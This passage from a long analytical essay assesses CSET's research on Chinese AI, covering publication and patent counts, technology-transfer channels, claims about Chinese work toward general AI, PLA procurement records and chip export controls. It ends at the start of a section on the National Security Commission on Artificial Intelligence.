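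CSET's data has also reached the public through the AI Index, whose 2022 to 2024 editions used it to count AI papers. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) still republishes CSET's numbers. According to the 2026 AI Index, China leads in publications, citations and patents granted, and its share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. That increase is the best evidence that CSET read the trend correctly in 2022. Futurism (2026) concluded from the same edition that China was "clearly taking the lead" in any AI arms race.

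The private investment figures in that edition, by contrast, favor the United States. CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) reports $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1, but notes that guidance funds complicate the comparison. It also gives China 17.8 percent of the world's AI papers, while the Almanac gives it 25 percent, because the share depends heavily on how papers are sorted.

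Patent counts have the same problem, but worse. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford research brief, found that the US patent office's dataset identified fewer than 40 percent of true AI patents, and that nearly 60 percent of the patents it labeled as AI were not. With a better classifier, China still leads in the number of AI patents, but it learns more from American inventions than the US learns from Chinese ones.

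*Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026), a paper by researchers at MIT, found a similar split in how scientists use AI. It reported that China leads the world in scientific papers that use large AI models, but that American scientists use more powerful models and their papers have more impact even when the models are of similar size.

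## CSET's warnings about technology transfer and Chinese work on general AI

CSET's estimates of Chinese research spending were lower than many people in Washington expected, but some of its other work was more alarming. William Hannas, its lead analyst, had co-written the 2013 book *Chinese Industrial Espionage*. At CSET, he and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang argued that China was using knowledge collected abroad to help build its AI. They later argued that Chinese scientists were pursuing human-level AI through approaches that Americans were ignoring.

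### Channels for foreign technology

In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang (2019) sorted the ways that technology reaches China into three groups.

| Group | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Breaks no law in the country that the technology comes from | Study at American universities, joint research, buying companies, Chinese laboratories in the United States |
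| Illegal | Breaks such a law | Espionage, hacking, breach of contract, deliberate patent infringement |
| "Extralegal" | Outsiders usually can't examine the transfer, so they can't know whether it is legal | Talent recruitment programs, technology transfer centers, business parks for returning scholars, Chinese professional associations abroad |

Hannas and Chang judged that the main channels for transferring AI technology to China were not illegal, although most of the American debate was about theft. Their study used only unclassified sources and left out espionage, and they added that documented cases of it might not exist. They also rejected the idea that China could only copy.

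Hannas and Chang drew their evidence mostly from Chinese policies, websites and recruitment notices. The State Council's 2017 plan told officials to use "special channels and policies" to recruit leading AI experts. Notices inviting scholars to start companies in China listed up to ten fields that officials wanted, and AI rose from eighth place in a 2018 notice to second in 2019. A Chinese scholars' group in Virginia that finds projects for the city of Tangshan offered two AI-related projects in 2010 and eight in 2019. Hannas and Chang also searched for AI specialists in the Thousand Talents Plan, China's best-known scheme for recruiting scientists from abroad. They stopped at 100 examples, most of them from the United States.

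These documents are good evidence that Chinese officials wanted foreign AI expertise and had built many organizations to get it, but much weaker evidence of how much China gained. The search stopped at 100 names, so it can't measure the program, and many of the activities that Hannas and Chang described, such as conferences and visiting lectures, are a normal part of science everywhere. They acknowledged that they couldn't measure whether joint laboratories helped China more than the United States.

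Hannas and Chang doubted that any pressure would make China give up these practices, so most of their advice was about managing them. They proposed a task force under the Director of National Intelligence to track technology deals on a much larger scale than existing reviews of foreign investment did. They also recommended standards for judging which transfers were harmful, warnings to universities and companies, more support for American science education, and help for foreign AI students to stay and become citizens.

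### The diplomats' wish list

A second CSET study, *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021), used a narrower source, a monthly bulletin published by China's science ministry. The bulletin lists foreign projects that the ministry's more than 140 science and technology diplomats, who work in embassies and consulates, think Chinese firms might want to work with. Of the 642 projects listed from 2015 to 2020, 171, or 27 percent, mentioned terms related to AI. Russia had the most projects, with 112, and the United States had 77. The Chinese consulate in Houston, which closed in July 2020, had referred 89 percent of the American ones.

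CSET also translated the blank forms that Chinese organizations use to request the diplomats' help. One form has a question about whether the technology they want is under foreign export restrictions, and another has a question about whether they will consider only ethnic Chinese recruits. These questions reveal more about the system than the list does, since the list includes items like a floor-cleaning machine and a biodegradable coffee cup.

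To see whether China got the technology it wanted, Fedasiuk and colleagues picked 30 companies at random from the 2015 and 2016 reports. They counted 14 that had formed a Chinese partnership or "otherwise exposed" their intellectual property, eight that had not, and eight unclear cases. They concluded that the diplomats were "largely successful" in acquiring foreign technical information.

Their own case notes support a weaker conclusion. Only seven of the 14 had a sale, investment, license or partnership agreement with a Chinese partner, and in one of those cases a Chinese firm bought the Norwegian company Goodtech five days before the diplomats filed their report on it. The other seven included:

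- an Austrian firm that had shown an aircraft design in Shanghai more than three years before the diplomats' report
- a British firm whose software developer took a job in Shenzhen
- a South Korean firm that attended a conference in Chengdu

That leaves six of 30 cases in which a deal followed the report, and the diplomats may not have caused those either, since companies in the bulletin were often already looking for Chinese partners. Fedasiuk and colleagues told readers to treat the list as "a signal of intent, not capability". They made no formal recommendations but urged Washington to work with its allies, which hosted more than 70 percent of the projects.

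### Suspicion of Chinese scientists

Critics say warnings like these encouraged Americans to suspect scientists because of their ancestry. The 2019 report gives them some support. Hannas and Chang's list of people involved in "extralegal" transfers includes members of Chinese professional associations, organized alumni of Chinese technical universities, and Chinese postdoctoral researchers at US government facilities, so a scientist could fit the description by joining an alumni club. Hannas and Chang also concluded that the Chinese state and the diaspora had responded to AI "in lockstep", although they had earlier described much of the system as disorganized and said the associations varied in how closely they identified with China.

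The report came out in 2019, a year after the Justice Department started its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. The department ended the program in February 2022, when the official in charge acknowledged that it had created a harmful perception of bias against people with ties to China. One news item that CSET reposted introduced the report by describing a criminal case over visas for supposed research scholars. Readers could easily have missed that Hannas and Chang thought the main channels for technology transfer were not illegal.

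CSET can't have started this suspicion. The China Initiative began before CSET opened, and the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, dates the decline in scientific relations to the mid-2010s in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. CSET's researchers also repeatedly argued for keeping foreign talent. *Untangling the Web*, by Imbrie and Fedasiuk, quotes the head of US counterintelligence, who said in 2019 that "99.9%" of Chinese students were in the country legitimately. Some of the blame belongs to the Chinese government, whose recruitment form asks about ethnicity.

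These are good answers to the charge that CSET wanted Chinese scientists kept out. They don't excuse the "extralegal" category, which put people under suspicion for belonging to a group, without evidence that they had transferred anything. No prosecution is clearly linked to the CSET reports, but a list like that probably made it easier for officials to treat ordinary ties to China as warning signs.

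Hannas and Chang were better at predicting the methods of transfer. They warned in 2019 that transfers would become harder to see as they required less physical access, and in 2026 US agencies accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones.

### Brain-inspired AI and the 850 papers

From 2020 Hannas and Chang wrote mainly about what Chinese scientists were trying to build. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) described a national effort to "merge" human and artificial intelligence, which included AI modeled on the brain, detailed mapping of the brain's wiring, and devices that connect brains to computers. Some of the scientists hoped this would lead to AGI, but Hannas and colleagues found no sign that a breakthrough was near. Chinese scientists agreed almost unanimously that advanced AI needed international safety agreements, and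 CSET advised Washington to identify those who could lead such work in China, which was close to what CSET's donors had hoped for.

In 2023 Hannas's team at CSET searched for Chinese papers from 2018 to 2022 on a dozen kinds of research that it thought might lead to general AI, such as memory, reasoning and learning from few examples. The team discarded thousands of papers on routine applications and kept 850. It concluded that China's claims to be working toward general AI were "genuine and must be taken seriously".

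This method can show that such research exists, but not that China is doing more of it than anyone else. The team chose papers that fit the topic and didn't collect a comparable set of American papers. Many of the topics, including computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by reward), are also standard areas of AI research that scientists pursue for other reasons.

The team almost certainly overstates the share of papers produced by five Beijing institutions, which it puts at 70 percent. It added the five institutions' totals, which counts their joint papers more than once. By the team's own averages, each paper involved about 1.7 Chinese institutions. Beijing probably still leads, but by a smaller margin.

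Some readers mistook the collection for a ranking of countries, though the team had not compared them. Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* reported that the 850 studies showed China ahead of the West, and specifically the United States, in AGI research.

### The 2025 reports on Wuhan and robots

Hannas and Chang became more confident after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American observers with its models in early 2025. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) took DeepSeek's success as confirmation that the United States and China were "in a race" to build AGI, and called AGI a goal of China's national government as well as its companies. They cited their own 2023 study and DeepSeek's description of itself on a website for sharing models. This is good evidence about DeepSeek but not much evidence about the government.

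The rest of the report is about a project in the inland city of Wuhan. Two state-backed groups there are putting AI into local industry and building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which millions of software agents imitate people. Its developers say officials could use it to test policies and monitor population movements. They also expect the AI to grow more capable by interacting with a realistic environment, and eventually to become AGI. Hannas and colleagues thought the project would spread across China if the trial succeeded, and raised the prospect of a system for social control.

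The project exists, and its developers do talk about AGI. But most of the evidence comes from local newspapers, officials and the institutes themselves, who all have reasons to make the project sound impressive. The simulator might allow social control, which is a danger even if it never leads to AGI.

Hannas and colleagues also cited a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which they called its "AGI Guide". In a later report, they quoted nearly the same passage from a foundation document issued the same day, whose title refers to "Explainable, Generalizable Next-Generation AI". The foundation was funding work relevant to general AI, but the label "AGI" seems to have been CSET's.

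The later report, *China's Embodied AI*, covered AI that learns by acting in the world through robots, vehicles or simulations. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argued that many Chinese scientists see this as a path to AGI that avoids the weaknesses of language models. Their best official evidence is a 2024 guide from China's national standards library that grades embodied AI in stages, with AGI as the last. They also quoted many prominent scientists and listed government plans for robots.

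Their paper counts are less impressive. Tsinghua University led with 43 papers on embodied AI from 2022 to September 2025, compared with hundreds of thousands of Chinese AI papers in CSET's database. The count was rising quickly, though, and the search probably missed robotics papers that didn't use the term. Hannas and colleagues conceded that the research might lead only to better robots. Language models have become much better at reasoning since the report came out, which weakens the argument that they need replacing.

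Press coverage focused on the race between the United States and China. CSET promoted a Newsweek article about the Wuhan report under the headline *China's Next Level AI Could Overtake US*, and The Washington Times (2025) called the project one of China's most aggressive efforts to reach AGI. Hannas, however, told Newsweek that spending billions more on data centers wasn't enough and that the United States should try competing approaches.

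### A national center for monitoring foreign science

Hannas and his colleagues repeatedly proposed a public body to follow foreign science using open sources. In the one-page memo *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues called for an independent agency, like the National Science Foundation, outside the intelligence community. They argued that the intelligence agencies favor secret sources and face legal limits on sharing information. The center would help officials decide what research to fund and which foreign partnerships to pursue, and detect unwanted technology transfers.

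They contrasted this with China, which they said had more than 60,000 people collecting and analyzing foreign science from open sources. In January 2021 CSET put the number at 100,000, including field operatives. CSET built a prototype "watchboard" for tracking Chinese AI in 2022, but Hannas and colleagues were still asking for a national monitoring effort in December 2025.

This is probably the best idea in these reports, and it doesn't depend on believing in a race. Hannas and colleagues wanted the monitors to test Chinese claims as well as collect them, which would help correct exaggerations like Jamieson's $70 billion figure. The risk is that an agency created to prevent surprises would have more reason to issue warnings than to withdraw them.

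### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Many specialists on Chinese policy disagree with Hannas and Chang about Beijing's aims. They include Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, Graham Webster, who helped to translate the 2017 plan, and Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy. They argue that the government mainly wants to spread useful AI through the economy. The government's main statement on the subject, the AI+ policy of 2025, doesn't mention AGI. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore" paths to general AI.

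The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power for a single attempt at AGI. Advanced chips are scarce in China, and *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, identifies them as the country's greatest weakness in any race to AGI. A government determined to reach AGI first would have a strong reason to concentrate its chips, but China has many separate computing centers run by cities, universities and telecom companies.

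In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a contributor to The Wire China (2025) called the story of an escalating race "powerful, yet misleading". A writer in the policy journal American Affairs warned Americans against assuming that China had settled for second best, and suggested that the country's emphasis on open models and practical uses was a sincere choice.

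The strongest reply is that Chinese leaders don't have to choose between the two goals. Hannas and colleagues argued in their report on embodied AI that Chinese thinking also treats putting AI into factories and robots as a way to develop AGI. If so, a policy on adoption that never mentions AGI could still help bring it about. The government has also paid for work aimed more directly at AGI. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, it made the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence host to a national laboratory for general AI, although how ambitious that sounds in English depends on the translation.

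Chinese companies are more explicit. DeepSeek says its purpose is to make AGI a reality. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. The analyst in China Brief treated such statements as part of a national system in which the state provides computing centers, research money and standards while companies build the products. The analyst concluded that the Party now considers AGI attainable and necessary.

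That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Executives have commercial reasons to promise superintelligence, and a government can support a company without sharing all its ambitions. But the absence of a central project doesn't prove that there is no race. The United States hasn't pooled its computing power under one government project either, and its companies are trying to build AGI. Chinese laboratories could compete with them whatever is in the Five-Year Plan.

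The evidence suggests that the Chinese government funds research on general AI and lets companies pursue it, but hasn't organized its resources around developing it first. Moving advanced chips from scattered computing centers into one laboratory would be a much better sign that its aims had changed than another mention of AGI in a plan.

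## What Chinese military purchasing records show

Government plans and scientific papers reveal little about what the PLA does with AI, and patents reveal no more, as Kania told the 2019 hearing. But Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies post many of their purchases online so that suppliers can bid, and CSET has collected tens of thousands of these notices. They are probably the best public evidence of how the PLA uses AI, though CSET's researchers have sometimes drawn conclusions that the notices don't support, and journalists have often gone further.

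### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA divides its modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization means modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and the PLA announced in 2020 that it had basically finished that stage. Informatization connects these forces through networks so commanders can share data and aim precision weapons. Intelligentization adds AI and machines that act with little human control. Kania (2017) gave American readers an early account of this stage in a report for CNAS.

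*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study, points out that the PLA has never officially explained how it would fight an intelligentized war and deliberately keeps its definitions vague. Officers and defense academics have filled the gap with thousands of articles. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), CSET's first big study of purchasing records, quotes one from the PLA's newspaper that predicts "machine-on-machine" fighting.

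Most PLA writers describe a contest between networks. Sensors on satellites, ships and drones collect data, AI combines it and suggests a course of action, and commanders strike before the enemy can respond. The main target is the enemy's network, because forces without radar and communications can't fight well together. PLA writers think the US military is particularly vulnerable to such attacks. But the PLA is building networks on the American model, and Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell how it planned to protect them.

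In August 2020 CSET published a review of 58 journal articles written since 2016 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics. The articles tended to overrate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared this to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Chinese officers were reading that the United States was already ahead at a time when officials in Washington were hearing that China might overtake it. The Chinese writers also feared that AI would make wars more likely to start or escalate by accident.

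CSET advised Washington to preserve its lead by restricting the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced chips, but also to avoid an arms race. These recommendations are hard to combine because the Chinese experts often cited the American lead as a reason for China to spend more.

Bresnick's study covered 130 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Most of these writers thought the United States was ahead. Their complaints were often mundane:

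- Some units still recorded data on paper and seldom digitized it.
- China had not fought a war in over four decades, so it had little combat data for training AI, and its exercises were a poor substitute.
- Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones.
- Officers might not trust recommendations that an AI system couldn't explain.

Two of these problems, sensors and combat data, are probably worse for China than for the United States. The US military faces similar versions of the others.

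Bresnick cautioned that many of the articles' writers had no access to secret programs, and that those who did could not write about them. He reasoned that Chinese experts rarely criticize the PLA openly, so he also counted their recommendations as evidence of weakness. This is sensible, but an article calling for better sensors then counts as evidence of weakness even if the writer only wanted funding. The articles also predate capable Chinese language models.

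The German Marshall Fund introduced Bresnick's study in its *Chinese Perspectives on Military Uses of AI* by describing China as "poised to overtake the West" in AI, but most of the Chinese writers he studied did not believe this about their armed forces.

### The 343 contracts

For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 notices that Chinese military units and defense companies published between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Most were inquiries, requests for bids and other paperwork, but 21,086 announced contract awards. Of those, 18,354 were public and gave details such as the buyer and the winner.

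The team searched the names of these contracts for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "robot" and "intelligent", and found 523 matches. It then read them and excluded 180, such as contracts for automatic drilling equipment and for military education, which had matched the word "learning". The remaining 343 were 1.9 percent of the public contracts. This was still a broad definition of AI that included off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution.

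| Use | Contracts | Share of the 343 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous or "intelligent" vehicles, mostly drones | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predicting repairs, and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automatic target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

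The categories are approximate. As a check, the team asked an AI research assistant to sort the contracts, and it agreed with them half the time, or 62 percent of the time after they had revised some labels. Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote in the report's conclusion that "a plurality" of the contracts concerned information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, but their table shows four times as many for vehicles.

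Most of the purchases were small. The 205 contracts with a published price averaged about $240,000, and the most expensive cost $3 million. The army ordered $900,000 worth of "drone swarm targets" and hired the AI company 4Paradigm to build decision software for battalion and company commanders. The navy's aviation university wanted software to spot ships automatically. The few command systems that the team could learn much about seemed designed to help officers make decisions rather than replace them.

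Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 suppliers. Of these, 166 were private companies, most with fewer than 50 employees. Two-thirds of the private companies (108) were founded after 2010, but they made up only 40 percent of all the suppliers. The executive summary therefore overstates their share when it describes most of the suppliers as private companies founded after 2010.

Only 22 of the 273 suppliers (8 percent) were on any of three US government lists that restrict trade with or investment in Chinese companies. Some of the others resold American equipment. One Beijing firm, which mainly distributed imported measuring instruments, won a contract to supply sensors to a state aerospace company that the Pentagon had listed as military. The American firm Sequoia Capital had invested in 4Paradigm. But an unlisted supplier didn't necessarily use American technology or money. Many were missing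 from the lists because officials can't easily keep track of hundreds of tiny, new companies.

### How $49 million became $1.6 billion

The best-known number in *Harnessed Lightning* is its estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The contracts with published prices added up to $49 million. (An endnote gives the same sum as 3.5 billion yuan, which is ten times too much.)

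To estimate the Chinese military's AI spending, Fedasiuk and colleagues began with China's official defense budget for 2021, which was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year for which China published a breakdown, 41 percent went to equipment. The same share of the 2021 budget would be about $86 billion. They assumed that AI's share of this money was the same as its share of public contracts, 1.9 percent, which gives $1.6 billion.

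The 1.9 percent figure is a weak basis for the estimate because it is a share of contracts, not of money. A contract for ball bearings counts as much as one for a combat drone, and the equipment budget also pays for warships and missiles that rarely appear in public notices. If the 138 AI contracts without a price cost as much on average as the others, the total for eight months was about $82 million, or roughly $120 million a year. The published estimate is 13 times that annual figure.

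Fedasiuk and colleagues called $1.6 billion a floor because secret projects are probably the most expensive and because much AI spending is on research. They may be right that the true figure is higher. But if AI projects are cheaper than other military purchases, as the small contracts suggest, the estimate could also be too high, so it isn't a floor. The researchers wrote that the number holds "if public contracts reflect" the PLA's priorities, but most people who quoted it left out that condition.

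They then compared this minimum for purchases with $2.7 billion, the upper end of CSET's 2019 estimate of spending on defense-related AI research, and concluded that Chinese military spending on AI was probably "on par with" American spending. The two figures don't form a range because they measure different kinds of spending.

The American side of the comparison is also a problem. Earlier studies had put the Pentagon's 2020 spending at $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Because Fedasiuk and colleagues counted drones as AI when they looked at China, a fair American total includes both categories, or $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. That barely overlaps with their Chinese range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion. Lower prices in China would narrow the gap, but taken at face value these figures suggest the United States was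 spending more.

### "A small fraction" and "extraordinary progress"

In its summary of the report, CSET writes that AI "so far represents a small fraction" of the PLA's purchasing. A few paragraphs later it concludes that the Chinese military "has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI systems". Both could be true, since a small amount of purchasing can grow quickly. But the contracts cover eight months of one year, and CSET had no earlier set to compare them with, so they are decent evidence that AI's share was small but no evidence of progress.

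Reporters emphasized the second conclusion. The Record's headline was *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat*, although the article noted that even $2.7 billion was far below the $70 billion figure that had circulated in Washington since Jamieson's speech. National Defense, a trade magazine, called its article *China Matching Pentagon Spending*.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* went furthest beyond the study's findings. Its headline was about research, which the study had not measured, and its opening sentence said the Chinese military could be spending "as much or even more" than the American one. That is possible but unlikely on a like-for-like comparison, because the estimated ranges for the two countries barely overlap. China looks clearly ahead only if readers compare its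 total, including drones, with the Pentagon's AI spending alone. The newspaper also reversed the finding about suppliers, reporting that just 22 of the 273 were *not* subject to American restrictions, when 22 was the number that were. Anyone who relied on the article would have thought the restrictions covered nearly every supplier, and missed the problem the researchers most wanted to bring to Washington's attention. On its own news page, CSET repeated the newspaper's claim that China could be investing more than the United States.

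Fedasiuk also wrote two articles of his own. In *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, an essay for Politico Magazine, he was skeptical of warnings that China was automating war with "doomsday"-like weapons and said its most promising uses of AI were back-office jobs like predicting repairs. *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, written for the defense site Breaking Defense, was more alarming. In it, he reported that more than one in 20 contracts from the PLA's main service branches involved AI or "intelligent" equipment. That is accurate (188 of 3,726 contracts), but he didn't mention that the share across the whole dataset was 1.9 percent.

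Though inflated, the report's estimate was a correction for officials who still believed that spending was $70 billion a year. People who learned of the report through the headlines probably took it as another reason to think that China was catching up or already ahead.

### What a purchase notice leaves out

About a quarter of the 66,207 notices were marked confidential or secret. CSET could count them but could not read the details, and the most sensitive programs may never have appeared in the database. These gaps matter most for the reassuring findings, such as the count of only 15 contracts for command and control. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought the most important projects of that kind were probably secret.

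A contract award notice lists a winner and sometimes a price, but it doesn't prove that anything was delivered. CSET had no matching delivery records, and the same dataset contains 2,845 notices that changed or canceled earlier ones.

The notices also don't show whether a system works. They contain few technical details, so CSET's researchers often turned to the suppliers' advertisements. One company that sold language software to the PLA advertised a system that could translate foreign speech with 80 percent accuracy, which would be too low for it to be a good intelligence tool. Chinese defense engineers also use "intelligent", "automatic" and "unmanned" loosely. Even for drones, the largest category, Fedasiuk and colleagues could not tell how much AI was involved.

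The purchasing records are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of how strong it is. An army that spends money on something wants it, and a buyer has less reason to exaggerate than a general giving a speech. Contracts leave out problems with data and trust, so Chinese experts' complaints about these help to fill the gap.

### Ninety-seven chips

Fedasiuk and colleagues had noticed that the PLA was buying American-designed processors, and CSET followed this up in June 2022 with *Silicon Twist*. Researchers searched the same 66,000 records and found 24 public contracts for 97 individual AI chips. The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi designed nearly all of them. CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

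Ninety-seven chips is very few, since a large AI laboratory uses thousands. The finding mattered mainly because it suggested that PLA units could get around existing American rules, which tried to block sales to particular military buyers. PLA units could order through small intermediaries, or buy finished systems from Chinese companies and universities that were free to import chips. CSET thought officials would struggle to stop either practice by adding names to a list of restricted buyers.

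The paper proposed rules based on a chip's technical features, regardless of the buyer. But it warned that a complete embargo would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry, and it was too uncertain to say confidently whether the PLA's access should be restricted at all. eeNews Europe reflected that caution in its headline, *Beware an embargo on AI chips to China says report*, and noted that secret purchases might look different. Four months later the Biden administration issued controls based on chip performance.

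### Military-civil fusion in the 2023–2024 records

CSET's next large study of contracts, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined who the suppliers were. It traces military-civil fusion back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defense factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the phrase in 2007, and Xi Jinping made the policy central to his defense policy. Under Xi, it is also meant to make the slow state-owned defense companies compete for work. Beijing now uses the phrase less in public, but McFaul and colleagues don't think its goals have changed.

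The researchers gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, using keyword searches and a language model to sort them. In these records, military-civil fusion looks much like ordinary government contracting. In all, 3,789 organizations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. Of the 338 that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions.

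Eleven of the top 15 contract winners were still state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defense sector. This is a more cautious picture than Fedasiuk gave in 2021, when he said in the South China Morning Post that military-civil fusion was "paying real dividends". McFaul and colleagues thought it was unclear whether the policy had caused the spread of new suppliers. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* was less careful and described the Chinese military as "systematically harnessing" civilian firms.

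McFaul and colleagues also claim in the brief that purchasing grew. Because some notices from early 2023 were missing, they compared only the months from May to December in each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, which they report as a 16 percent increase. The correct figure is 20 percent, and they probably divided by the later number instead of the earlier one. They also describe the eight-month period as seven months. They correctly report that the value rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The number of notices therefore grew faster than their total value, and part of the rise in notices may reflect more small contracts or more frequent publication.

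The 2,090 notices with stated values came to $535.5 million over the two years, an average of about $256,000. If the other notices were worth the same on average, the total would be around $730 million, or $370 million a year. This is less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion that CSET had estimated for 2020, but public contracts are only part of the spending, so it doesn't refute that estimate. McFaul and colleagues described their sample as a small fraction of Chinese military spending and didn't use it to estimate a national total.

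The two teams collected and sorted their records differently, so much of the increase from 343 notices in eight months of 2020 to 1,249 in eight months of 2024 could come from their methods rather than from a rise in purchases.

### Purchase requests and the case for limiting chips

In *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), CSET moved from studying contracts to studying the requests that come before them. The PLA publishes these requests to attract bids, especially from companies that haven't worked with it before, so they describe what it wants in more detail than award notices do. The team collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset by hand. It focused on requests for command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

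In one request, a unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others asked for software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, tools for making and detecting deepfakes, systems that recognize people by their walk, and better ways to find American ships and submarines. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants AI to help with decisions partly because it has doubts about its own officers.

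Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, which looks like experimentation. These findings are harder to check than those of *Harnessed Lightning*, whose contract data CSET had put online. Probasco and colleagues didn't cite individual requests because the documents were sensitive and had disappeared from the internet. They also chose not to count requests by type, since many covered several tasks or gave too little detail. As a result, their study can't show whether command systems have become a larger part of the PLA's purchasing since 2020, when they were among the least common purchases.

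Probasco and colleagues recommended better defenses against Chinese surveillance, faster American purchasing, and talks with China about the responsible use of AI in military decisions. They also warned that relaxing controls on chip exports would help the PLA.

Two of them, McFaul and Bresnick, expanded on that warning in April 2026, two days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to discuss bills to tighten the controls. The Trump administration had recently made it possible for Nvidia to sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to China. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* argued that American chips reach the PLA in two ways. Chinese companies use them to train AI models that the PLA then adopts, and the PLA tries to get the chips itself.

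McFaul and Bresnick cited military purchasing requests for systems built on DeepSeek and other Chinese models. In 2025, military units wanted DeepSeek for translation, analyzing flight paths, controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and training for cyberattacks. DeepSeek had trained its models on American-designed chips. McFaul and Bresnick concluded that slowing China's leading AI laboratories would also slow its armed forces.

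This half of their case is stronger because it doesn't depend on the PLA buying chips. It also explains why rules aimed only at military buyers would fail. But the controls can't take back models that the PLA has already downloaded. A request for a chatbot that translates and drafts documents is also weak evidence that a better chatbot would change the military balance.

The evidence that the PLA wants the chips themselves is weaker. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China. A year earlier, another unit wanted to rent time on a computing cluster with Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick reported hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. These requests are good evidence against the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. They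 don't prove that anyone supplied the chips, and an order for 16 is small enough that a smuggler could probably fill it under almost any export rules.

McFaul and Bresnick admitted that they couldn't assess how much the PLA uses American chips, and that many of the documents required Chinese technology instead. This was a change from the 2020 records, in which CSET had found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The export controls may have pushed the PLA toward Chinese suppliers, as Fedasiuk and colleagues had warned they could, or Chinese chips may have improved enough to use.

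Bresnick returned to the case in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, pointing out that ByteDance and Alibaba still train models on advanced American chips in data centers outside China. In the April article, he and McFaul left discussion of the controls' economic costs to others and did not mention the talks with China that they had recommended two months earlier.

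## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

While CSET was publishing its first estimates of Chinese AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), created by Congress, was studying the same subject. The commission started work in the spring of 2019, a few months after CSET opened, and approved a 756-page final report on March 1, 2021. Jason Matheny sat on the commission while he was running CSET, so its members had easy access to CSET's research, but they made little use of the parts that might have made them less alarmed.

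### Who sat on the commission

Congress created the commission in the defense act of August 2018, five months before CSET opened. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, the act required the commission to study national competitiveness and ways to keep America's technological advantage, as well as international cooperation, ethics and the risks of using AI in war.

Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, as The Washington Times (2021) reported. The chair was Eric Schmidt, who had compared China's 2017 plan to Sputnik. The vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary whom Schmidt's speech had reminded of Khrushchev. VentureBeat noted that the commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andrew Jassy of Amazon. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the federal government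 is a valuable customer.

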